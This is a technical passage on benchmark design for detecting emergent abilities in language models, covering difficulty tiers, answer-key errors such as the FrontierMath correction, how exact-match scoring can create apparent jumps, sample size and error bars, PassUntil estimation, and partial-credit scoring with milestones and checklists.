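Suppose the builder makes the hard tier more realistic by placing the two eight-digit numbers in a long set of accounts. One model adds such numbers correctly 85% of the time but finds the right pair in the text only 20% of the time, so it scores 17%. The next model adds correctly 88% of the time and finds the numbers 95% of the time, so it scores 84%. This appears as a large jump in addition, although addition improved by only three points. To find the cause, the builder can put easy three-digit sums in the same accounts. If the first model fails those too, the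 problem is the length of the text, which belongs in a separate test.

Choi and colleagues' puzzles include a cipher task in English and Korean, and the Korean version also requires the model to split syllable blocks into letters and rejoin them. Three Qwen3.5 models, from smallest to largest, scored 28%, 35% and 65% on the English cipher and 6%, 0% and 27% on the Korean one. On a separate task that tests only splitting and rejoining syllables, the same models scored 12%, 1% and 46%, so the smaller models probably had trouble with Korean spelling. Someone who had labelled the Korean puzzles "hard ciphers" might have concluded instead that advanced code-breaking emerges in the largest model. Choi and colleagues avoid this mistake by reporting the two ciphers as different tasks, and they note that the two versions are not strict translations.

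Deriving hard items from easy ones is one way to follow the rule. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), one model writes a problem and another tries to solve it. Whenever the solver succeeds, the writer produces a harder variant. The benchmark keeps every version, so each hard item has an easier version to compare it with. This rules out differences between easy and hard items that come from using unrelated problems. The writer can still make a variant harder through convoluted wording, so someone has to read the items and name what changed.

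### Placing the tiers and dividing the items

Each group of models in the series needs at least one tier on which it scores well away from both 0 and 100%. A workable target is 20% to 80%, where an item still gives at least 64% of its maximum information. The next table shows expected scores, calculated from the two-parameter formula with a = 1.5, for three evenly spaced groups of models on three evenly spaced tiers.

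| Models | Easy tier (b = −2) | Medium tier (b = 0) | Hard tier (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = −2) | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Middle (θ = 0) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Strong (θ = 2) | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |

Every group has one tier where it scores 50%. A benchmark with only the hard tier would give scores of 0.2%, 5% and 50%, which looks like a sudden jump even though the groups are equally spaced in ability. The final rise is 45 points, more than nine times the previous one, and is large enough to meet both size requirements in the addition plan. The easy and medium tiers show that the weaker models were improving all along.

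To set the tiers, the builder can run about 50 items at each difficulty setting on a weak, a middling and a strong model from outside the registered series. If the weak model scores zero even on the easy tier, the builder should add easier items, such as two-digit sums. If the strong model gets every hard item right, the test needs longer sums. The builder has to finish these trials and adjustments before the plan becomes final.

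With a fixed number of items, covering a wider range of difficulty means measuring each level less precisely. The addition plan splits 900 sums into an easy tier of 300 (three to five digits), a medium tier of 400 (six digits) and a hard tier of 200 (seven and eight digits). The medium tier is the largest because the registered claim is about six-digit sums, and small differences there matter most. The other tiers mainly have to show whether a model is at the floor, at the ceiling or somewhere between, which takes fewer items. Without a claim about a particular length, an equal split would be the sensible default.

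More tiers mean fewer items in each. *EsoLang-Bench* divides its 80 problems into four tiers of 20 because five tiers of 16 would have made comparisons within a tier too weak. Even with 20 items, one lucky answer raises the tier's score by 5 percentage points, so three tiers are enough for most small benchmarks.

Tiers that suit one group of models may not suit another. Dsouza and colleagues point out that a benchmark tuned to be hard for o4-mini may be only moderately hard for a stronger model. The order of the tiers carries over to other models better than the success rates do. Choi and colleagues tuned their tiers to a single model, yet across 12 models and 25 tasks, scores were lower on hard items than on easy ones in 255 of 300 model-task pairs.

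The exceptions tend to come from models that score near zero, which are often the ones that matter most for emergence. When Choi and colleagues tried to recalibrate the Korean cipher using the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reference, the model solved none of the original items. They reached the target rates by mixing in simpler "reverse-only" items, which made up 80% of the easy tier, 54% of the medium tier and 27% of the hard tier. These shares are close to the target success rates of 75%, 50% and 25%, which suggests that the model solved nearly all the simple items and hardly any of the others. A tier can therefore have a 50% success rate without containing any items of medium difficulty, so the builder should check results for individual items as well as the average.

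### Checking the items

An item with no solution, or with a wrong answer in the key, will look like a very hard item. The surest way to check generated items is to solve them with a conventional program. Berseth wrote one for each of the 37 tasks in *Agentick*, so the zero scores on its hard reasoning tasks probably don't mean that those tasks are impossible. Choi and colleagues used solvers to reject any puzzle without exactly one answer. A solver can also confirm that an item contains the kind of reasoning it is supposed to require, and *ArgGYM* keeps only the items that pass this check. The equivalent in the addition test is to count the carries in each sum.

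Items also need unambiguous answers, because otherwise the scorer may not recognise a correct solution. Ding and colleagues removed competition problems whose answers had no single standard form, and multiple-choice problems that made no sense without their options. When the builder cannot remove such items, two people can independently answer a sample of them, using only the instructions given to the model. If they disagree, or if the scorer rejects an answer that both consider right, the item needs rewriting.

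Leaked items, which have appeared in a model's training data, are especially troublesome when testing for sudden emergence. A leak affects only the models trained after it, so it can produce a jump at one point in the series. Newly generated items are the best protection, provided that no model in the series could have trained on them. *Agentick* uses separate random seeds for training and evaluation, but both sets are public, so a developer could generate the evaluation tasks and train on them. A benchmark builder can prevent this by drawing new seeds after all the models in the series have been released.

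The usual safeguard against leaks of handwritten items is to hold some back. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original version, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but eight problems are too few to prove much.

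A human baseline shows whether capable people can do the items under the stated conditions. Careful adults should get nearly every pencil-and-paper addition problem right, and if they don't, the instructions are probably at fault. The baseline is harder to interpret for expert problems. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a marketing agency, says that teams in a 2025 competition at MIT averaged 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after that competition, so faulty answers may have lowered the human scores too.

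### The FrontierMath correction

Expert review missed many errors in FrontierMath. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. It had first estimated the error rate at 7%. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and allowed for 10% to be cautious. In 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and people then checked its findings.

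Faulty items lower the highest score a model can reach. If a share e of the items have wrong answers in the key, a model that solves a share s of the items will score about s × (1 − e). If e is 42%, a perfect model would score 58%. This is the worst case, since right answers to some of the faulty items may still have been marked correct.

The earlier FrontierMath results are consistent with such a limit. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by some model, and estimated that repeated runs of the same models would level off below 70%. The correction later changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, so 57% had been sound. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but errors in the answer key may well explain part of the models' apparent limit.

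Epoch AI reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates and sources, but the correction could account for nearly all of the rise. A score of 35% is 17 of the 48 private problems, and if the model also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of the remaining 41, or 71%.

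The same error rate would ruin the addition test. A true rise of 60 points between neighbouring models would show up as 35, below the 40 points that the plan requires for a jump. The plan also requires a series to climb above 80% before it can refute the claim, which no model could do with a ceiling of 58%. Correcting the items halfway through the series would create a false jump, because a model scored with the new key would seem much better than an equally good one scored with the old key. Whenever the key changes, the builder has to rescore every model from its saved answers, and rerun every model on any item whose wording has changed.

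## Binary scoring: what it measures and the jumps it can create

The addition plan gives a model credit for a sum only if every digit is right. This rule, called exact match, suits any use where only a correct final answer has value, as Jason Wei argued for arithmetic. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) defend exact match on these grounds in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They argue that a smoother score may remove the jump from the plot but doesn't explain why the success rate people care about rose so suddenly.

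Binary scores are also easy to produce and require little judgment from graders. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, and the site's automatic judge scored all 15,840 attempts. A program got 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if it gave a wrong answer, crashed or ran out of time, so nobody had to decide how much credit a partly correct program deserved.

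Automatic verdicts can still be wrong. LeetCode's hidden tests don't cover every case, so the judge can accept a faulty program. About 7% of the attempts exceeded the time limit, and the same code might pass if resubmitted. Exact match is more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one. For example, it rejects "1,204" when the key has "1204", so the plan calls for figures without commas.

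### How errors compound

Suppose an item takes L steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets all L steps right with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong steps is L(1 − p). The table gives both values for five steps.

| Per-step success rate, p | All five steps right, p^5 | Expected number of wrong steps, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .03 | 2.50 |
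| .80 | .33 | 1.00 |
| .90 | .59 | 0.50 |
| .95 | .77 | 0.25 |
| .99 | .95 | 0.05 |

As p, the chance of getting each step right, rises, the average number of wrong steps falls at a constant rate, but the binary score rises faster and faster. On five-step items, raising p from .50 to .80 adds 30 points to the score, and raising it from .80 to .99, a smaller improvement, adds 62. The effect is stronger on longer items. With 20 steps, a model with p = .80 solves about 1% of the items and a model with p = .99 solves 82%.

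Steady progress on single steps can therefore meet the addition plan's definition of a jump. Suppose a six-digit sum takes six steps, and four successive models have per-step success rates of .3, .5, .7 and .9. Their scores on whole sums would be 0.1%, 1.6%, 11.8% and 53.1%. The last rise is 41 points, just over four times the largest earlier rise, so it meets both size requirements. The jump in whole sums would be real, since the second model gets almost none right and the fourth gets about half, but the models' ability to add digits would have improved steadily. To tell whether a jump in whole sums reflects a sudden improvement in adding digits, the builder has to keep every digit of every answer.

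### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the success rates of each step gives the exact probability of getting a single item right, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each rate is the probability of getting that step right given that the earlier ones were right. The result can be wrong if someone instead measures an average rate over many items and raises it to the power L, the number of steps.

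One reason the formula can underestimate the score is that items differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the five-step items, and gets each step right 60% of the time on the other half. Its average rate per step is 80%, so the formula predicts a score of 33% (0.8^5), but the true score is 54%. With the same average rate, the score would be 80% if all the steps of an item always succeeded or failed together.

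Differences in success rate between steps lower the score instead. If four steps have a success rate of 95% and the fifth has 20%, the average is again 80%, but the model solves only 16% of the items. A sudden improvement on the hard step alone would raise the score sharply, which is another reason to test the components separately.

Errors compound less when a model can notice and repair them. If it repairs a share s of its wrong steps before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)s. With p = .80 and five steps, a model that repairs none of its errors scores 33%, one that repairs half scores 59%, and one that repairs 90% scores 90%. A model that starts checking its work can therefore score much higher even if p hasn't changed. This matters most for models that write out long reasoning or run their own code, since they have many chances to go back and fix errors.

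### The case that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues built their critique on this compounding. They start from the observation that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct one, so a smooth fall in loss means a smooth rise in that probability. With N for the number of parameters, c for a positive constant and α for a negative one, the argument has three lines:

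- Loss per token = (N/c)^α
- Probability of getting one token right: p = exp(−(N/c)^α)
- Probability of getting all L tokens right ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

They concede that errors on different tokens are not independent and that the error rate varies along an answer. They call one step in their appendix "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". They offer the model as an illustration and claim only that its curves resemble the published ones.

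On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. With α = −1, a five-token answer requires five times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy, but in both cases accuracy rises from 5% to 95% over a 58-fold increase in parameters. This rise looks like a sudden jump only if the models tested are far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues list having too few large models as one cause of apparent jumps, along with the choice of score and having too few test items.

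The GPT-3 models were far apart in size. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Fitting the curve to the first two scores, using the smallest model's exact size of 6.7 billion, predicts 79% for the third. The 1% is rounded, so the prediction could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Two scores below 10% were therefore enough, in principle, to predict this well-known jump. The check is weak because it was done after the fact and had only one score left to predict, but it suggests that the jump needs no special explanation.

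Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed flat and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same answers by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^L.

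They then kept exact match and made the test larger. With enough extra sums, every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. This is their most useful result for a benchmark designer who has good reasons to keep a binary score. But it doesn't establish that the rise was gradual throughout, because they had no model to test between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap.

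For other model families, they had to rely on published results. They screened the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks use as their preferred score, using a measure that divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring models. Scores of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 60% across successive models give a value of 58, while a steady climb through 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60% gives 4. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

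The 92% doesn't by itself show that the metric causes the jumps, because exact match and multiple choice are common ways to score a language task. If nine BIG-Bench tasks in ten used them, about nine emergent cases in ten would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. The paper also warns that some jumps may be flukes, because BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations, which the paper rounds up to a million.

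Rescoring is better evidence because it keeps the task and the models fixed. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score.

Multiple-choice grade can create jumps without compounding, because it records only whether the correct option has the highest probability. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from .30 to .35, .40 and .45 over four models, while the best wrong option stays at .38. The grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly and the benchmark reports only whether it has passed a threshold. An average over many items jumps only if most of them pass the threshold between the same two models. This is more likely when the items in a tier are very similar, although benchmark builders otherwise want that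 similarity.

To show that a score can produce a jump by itself, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported cases. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to improve abruptly when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

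These experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump, and that it explains at least part of the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and LaMDA's multiple-choice results. They don't show how many of the other reported jumps have the same cause. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they wrote only that it is possibly responsible for some of them, and that others may be genuinely abrupt. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private at the time, so the researchers could not rescore those models' answers. The smooth curves also describe models that already existed, and nobody had used them to forecast the score of a larger one.

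### What a score of zero can hide

The extra sums that gave the small GPT-3 models nonzero scores improved the test's resolution, the smallest difference in success rate it can detect. A model with a true success rate of q fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives about 3/n as the highest success rate reasonably compatible with a score of zero. That limit is about 3% for 100 trials and 0.75% for 400, the size of the addition plan's medium tier. By the same calculation, a model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

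Compounding makes a score of zero even less informative. A model that solves 3% of five-step items gets each step right almost half the time, because .49^5 is about .03. So a model that scores 0 out of 100 on such items may get almost none of the individual steps right, or nearly half of them.

For scores well away from 0 and 100%, the usual 95% error bar is ±1.96√(q(1 − q)/n). At a score of 50%, that is about 10 points either way for 100 items and 5 points for 400. The formula is unreliable near zero. For 2 successes in 100, it gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for no successes it gives an error bar of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard replacement, gives 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 in 100. It, or another method designed for small counts, is a better choice for the weak models at the start of a curve.

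### More items or more attempts

A benchmark builder who needs more trials can write new items or rerun the existing ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from which questions are in the test. Rerunning the same items reduces only prediction noise, so reducing data noise requires new items.

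Zhou and colleagues give the variance of the score as (B + W/R)/n for n items and R attempts at each. B is the variance between items in the model's true success rate, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same item. If the builder cares only about these exact items, B drops out and the variance is W/(nR). The table gives 95% error bars for a model that scores 50%, with B = .19 and W = .06.

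| Design | Error bar for items of this kind | Error bar for these exact items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 attempt each | ±9.8 points | ±4.8 points |
| 100 items, 10 attempts each | ±8.7 points | ±1.5 points |
| 1,000 items, 1 attempt each | ±3.1 points | ±1.5 points |

The last two designs use the same number of attempts, but the one with more items is far more informative about the ability in general. The chosen values of B and W are close to typical for the LeetCode experiment, in which each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would have narrowed the wider error bar by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model in their main analysis. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five, so there was little random variation for repetition to average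 out.

A common mistake is to count repeated attempts at the same problem as independent trials. Doing this with 99 problems and five attempts each made the error bars half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems, and twice as wide as they should have been for the same problems. With correct error bars, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking of 16 models were too close to separate.

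These figures come from one benchmark and a setting that makes models' answers fairly predictable. In a tier of six-digit sums that are all about equally hard, B is near zero, so repeating old sums would be about as good as adding new ones, but there is no reason to repeat any because new sums are free. Handwritten problems are expensive, and for these Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of attempts per problem as √(W × cost of a problem / (B × cost of an attempt)). On their data, a second attempt becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts, and five attempts are best when a new problem costs about 88 attempts. They also recommend two or three attempts per problem in a pilot, since one is not enough to separate B from W.

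Comparing two models takes fewer items if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose neighbouring models score 50% and 55% on 400 items. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the difference is 5 ± 6.9 points, so it could easily be noise. If the models get different results on only 10% of the items, an item-by-item comparison gives 5 ± 3.1 points, and the difference is probably real. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that such pairing can let a test detect differences several times smaller.

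### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu and colleagues used repeated attempts for a different purpose, to measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling answers to an item until r of them pass, records the number of samples K, and estimates the success rate as r/K. If r is 1 and the first correct answer is the 20,000th sample, the estimate is 1/20,000 instead of zero. To limit computation, they set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 10,000 samples per item on a programming test and 100,000 on the others.

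They trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on code and text. In each series, they fitted a curve to the success rates of the six smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's success rate. The curve was exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive. This is the formula from Schaeffer and colleagues with the answer length absorbed into c. If it holds, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line.

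A single curve for the average success rate was only moderately accurate, because items improve at very different speeds. From the smallest model to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% on one programming problem but only from zero to 0.8% on another. Hu and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate curve to each item, using the model's loss on a correct answer as a guide for items with too few successes to fit. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the measured success rate.

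| Test | Training data | Measured rate, 2.4B model | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Code and text | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (name the film) | Code and text | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The paper's headline figure, an error of 0.05% on code, is the best of these four predictions and is partly due to luck. Even 1,600 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems could leave a standard error of up to 0.8% of the measured rate, more than ten times the reported error. The forecast also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and about 2.5 times the compute. That model solved less than 6% of the problems on average, so these experiments didn't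 test whether the curve would predict a rise to 50% or 80%.

PassUntil detected a trend that an ordinary test would probably have missed. At a success rate of 0.26%, a model that tried each of the 41 Emoji Movie items once would solve about 0.1 items on average. All seven models would most likely have scored zero.

### Growth that compounding cannot explain

Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to infer an odd rule from examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of them, the success rate grew faster than the formula predicts, and the gap widened as the models grew, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models had too few successes to determine the shape of the growth curve. Acceleration is worrying for anyone who wants advance warning of an ability, because a forecast from small models will be too low.

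Hu and colleagues prove that compounding alone would bend the curve the other way, with growth slowing relative to the straight line. If every step of a task follows the formula with its own exponent, the steps that improve quickly drive the early gains and the slowest step limits the later ones. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one with faster growth eventually takes over. This explanation fits their curves well, but they tested it only by fitting, and they describe that validation as superficial.

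The evidence for acceleration is also thin, since each task has only 20 questions. A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce a similar bend. For example, two questions could both follow the formula exactly with α = 1, one with c = 1 and the other with c = 10. The line for their average would then fall with a slope of 0.57 as N goes from 1 to 10 and 0.92 as N goes from 10 to 100, which looks like acceleration. Hu and colleagues fitted only the average on these tasks because they expected questions about a single skill to vary little in difficulty. Fitting a separate curve for each question would have tested that assumption.

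### Limits of the method

PassUntil works only when the chance level is zero. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random succeeds within about four draws, so the estimate reflects guessing rather than ability. Free-form answers can have the same problem. In Emoji Movie, an answer passed if it contained the film's title, so a rambling answer could pass by accident when the title was a common word such as "it". Hu and colleagues removed nine of the original 50 items for this reason. They also removed three Date Understanding items that a model could answer by copying from the question.

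The scorer also has to be far more reliable than in an ordinary test, where wrongly accepting 1 answer in 10,000 would not matter. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 100,000, that same error rate will produce about ten false successes for every real one.

The ratio r/K is also too high on average, even though it is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the success rate under which the observed number of draws is most probable. With r = 1 and a true rate of q, the first success comes on draw k with probability q(1 − q)^(k−1), and the estimate is then 1/k. Weighting each estimate by its probability and summing over all k gives a mean of −q ln(q)/(1 − q). At a true rate of .01, the mean is .047, nearly five times the true rate. At .001, it is .0069, about seven times the true rate.

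The excess comes from lucky early successes. One time in a hundred, a model with a success rate of .01 succeeds on its first draw and gets an estimate of 1. Averaging over more items doesn't remove this bias. The bias is a serious fault in a test for suddenness because it inflates the lowest rates the most, which makes a sudden rise look more gradual.

With r = 2, the mean estimate at a true rate of .01 is still .019. For any r of 2 or more, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias, as long as the builder doesn't stop the draws early. A fixed number of draws per item also avoids it. Hu and colleagues may have used a fixed number for HumanEval, since the success rates they list for two of its problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, and several are values that r/K cannot take when r is 1 or 2.

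The addition test doesn't need a stopping rule, because its generator can produce as many sums as the builder wants. If a model scores zero on the 400 six-digit sums, the builder can give it 3,000 new ones, with one attempt at each, and count the successes. The builder should commit to this follow-up in advance and report its results separately from the main score.

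## Partial credit: what it reveals and how it misleads

A model that gets every six-digit sum wrong may still get most of the digits right. A binary score gives it the same zero as a model that writes digits at random, while partial credit separates the two. But the benchmark builder then has to decide which parts of an answer deserve credit and how much. A poor choice can make a model appear to progress when it hasn't, or leave the jump in scores as abrupt as it was under binary scoring.

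The table lists the main kinds of score. The first two rows use the sum 482917 + 356248 = 839165.

| Score | Formula | Example | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | Correct parts ÷ all parts | 839155 has 5 of 6 digits right: .83 | The printed answer |
| Edit distance | 1 − edits needed ÷ length of the longer string | 39165 needs one insertion: 1 − 1/6 = .83 | The printed answer |
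| Milestones | Milestones reached ÷ all milestones | 16 of 32: .50 | A record of what the model did |
| Weighted rubric | Weights of the criteria met ÷ all weights | Weights 1, 2 and 3, first two met: 3/6 = .50 | The answer or record, and a judge |
| Probability of the right answer | p(correct) | .40 | The model's token probabilities |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Sum over options of (1 if correct, else 0, minus p)² | .40 on the right option, .20 on each of three wrong ones: .36 + 3 × .04 = .48 | Its probabilities for every option |

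### Credit for parts of an answer

Counting correct digits is easy, but it works only if the digits line up. If a model drops the first digit of a six-digit answer and writes 39165, comparing from the left gives no matches, even though all five digits are correct and in the right order. Edit distance avoids this problem because one insertion corrects the answer.

Either score changes the chance level. On the sum above, adding each column without carrying gives 738155, which has three of the six digits right. This shortcut earns nothing under exact match, but over many six-digit sums it would get about half the digits right. The builder therefore has to recalculate the chance level for every score by using it to grade the simple strategies.

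Questions with several correct options raise a similar problem. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test on microscope images, compares four scoring rules on a question whose correct options are A and B. One rule, F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of chosen options that are correct and R is the share of correct options that the model chose.

| Options chosen | Exact match | Proportional, but zero for any wrong option | F1 | Penalised F1 |
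|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | .50 | .67 | .40 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | .80 | .24 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | .67 | .15 |

Under plain F1, a model that selects all four options without looking at the picture scores .67, the same as a model that picks A, a correct option, and nothing else. The penalised version counts each wrong option six times and multiplies every imperfect answer's score by .6. Xiao and colleagues chose these numbers so that any answer with a wrong option would score below an incomplete answer with no wrong options. That works here, but if a question has three correct options, picking one of them earns .30, and so does picking all three plus a wrong one. The rule therefore needs checking on each type of question in a benchmark.

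### Milestones on a 32-step range

Long tasks divide naturally into stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has models attempt a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. It estimates that the full attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

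A binary score would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step. The step count put it halfway. The step count also allows a rough forecast. If every step is equally hard, and an attempt ends at the first step the model can't get past, the expected number of steps completed is p + p² + … + p^32, where p is the chance of getting past each one. An average of 16 then corresponds to a p of about .95 and a 22% chance of finishing. At that rate, ten attempts in a row would fail to finish about 9% of the time. The assumption of equal steps is crude, but it suggests that a complete run was possible before anybody had seen one.

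The average can also mislead on its own. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the rise from 16 to 22 came from the complete runs. The finish counts are also weak evidence. If the two models were equally able and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. Later results make a fluke less likely. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

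Milestone scores also depend on the token budget. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens spent, up to 100 million, and the strongest models were still improving at that limit. Scores are comparable only at the same budget, and some older models ran only to 10 million tokens. The range also has no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so a step earns the same credit whether or not it would trigger one.

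This kind of scoring works on closed models because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the builder has to control the environment, or at least keep a full record of each attempt.

### Rubrics and checklists

When a task has no fixed sequence of stages, a builder can score it with a rubric, or list of criteria. For the errand-planning test, the rubric might give 1 point for including all eight errands, 2 for allowing enough travel time and 3 for reaching every place while it is open. A plan that meets only the first two criteria gets .50. With equal weights it would get .67, even though it fails the criterion that makes the task hard.

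Writing a rubric for every task is slow, and judging the answers is slower. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had language models do most of this work for 87 agent tasks. People wrote general rules for writing checklist items. One model then drafted a checklist for each task from its instructions and its official pass/fail tests, without access to any attempt or reference solution. Each item had to quote the instructions, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in them. This produced 713 items, with a median of eight per task.

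A second model judged each attempt from its log, marking every item yes, no or abstain. Only tool outputs and file contents counted as evidence, so an agent got no credit for claiming to have finished. The score is the number of yeses divided by the total number of yeses and noes. Leaving out abstentions is fair to an agent whose log is incomplete, but it can produce odd results, such as a score of 100% for an attempt with two yeses and six abstentions. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge could decide.

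In one attempt, the log contained evidence for all nine checklist items, so the checklist score was 9/9, but the saved file failed the official tests. A variant that adds the official verdict as a tenth item scored the attempt 9/10, so a failed attempt could no longer get full marks. Another score, called Perfect, is 1 if the judge marked no item as failed. It leaves out the official verdict and agreed with it on only 66.4% of 4,455 attempts, so a checklist with no failed items is a poor substitute for passing the official tests.

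Five people assessed 96 attempts at 12 tasks to test the scores against human opinion. Before seeing the checklist, they rated the progress of each attempt and compared attempts at the same task. The table shows how often each method gave the higher score to the attempt people preferred, and how well its scores tracked their progress ratings.

| Method | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation with progress ratings |
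|---|---|---|
| Checklist tied to instructions and tests | .730 | .382 |
| TICK (an earlier method with model-written questions) | .691 | .162 |
| One overall mark out of 10 | .613 | .218 |
| The same five questions for every task | .569 | .132 |

The checklist did best on both measures, but its lead is uncertain because the 95% interval for its correlation, .114 to .628, overlaps with the interval for the overall mark. The people were also an imperfect standard. Their agreement on progress was only .466 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and when they saw only the logs, they gave failed attempts an average of 7.88 out of 10, against 8.86 for successful ones. When two people judged the same 12 checklist items, they agreed on all of them. That is a small sample, but it makes sense that people would agree more easily on whether the output file has a total row than on how far the agent got.

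Checklist scores also showed changes that pass rates had missed. Qin and colleagues compared attempts with and without a "skill", a package of written guidance for the agent. Among the 879 pairs in which both attempts failed, the checklist score rose by more than 10 points in 20.9% and fell by more than 10 in 18.7%. Since losses were nearly as common as gains, much of this could be ordinary variation between attempts. A benchmark builder would need several attempts per condition to tell.

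### How the points can mislead

Partial credit can reward steps that don't require the skill being tested. If a coding task has ten steps, and the first four are to open a folder, read the instructions, install a package and create an empty output file, any model that can use a command line gets 40%. The first model in the series that can do so appears to jump from 0 to 40% on a skill it doesn't have. The simplest remedy is to give no credit for set-up. If those steps have to stay, the builder can treat the score for set-up alone as a floor and rescale with (score − floor)/(1 − floor). With a floor of 0.4, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.25. Qin and colleagues checked four attempts in which the agent did no real work, and all four scored zero. A script that does the set-up and then stops would be a harder test of a checklist, because it would earn any points given for set-up.

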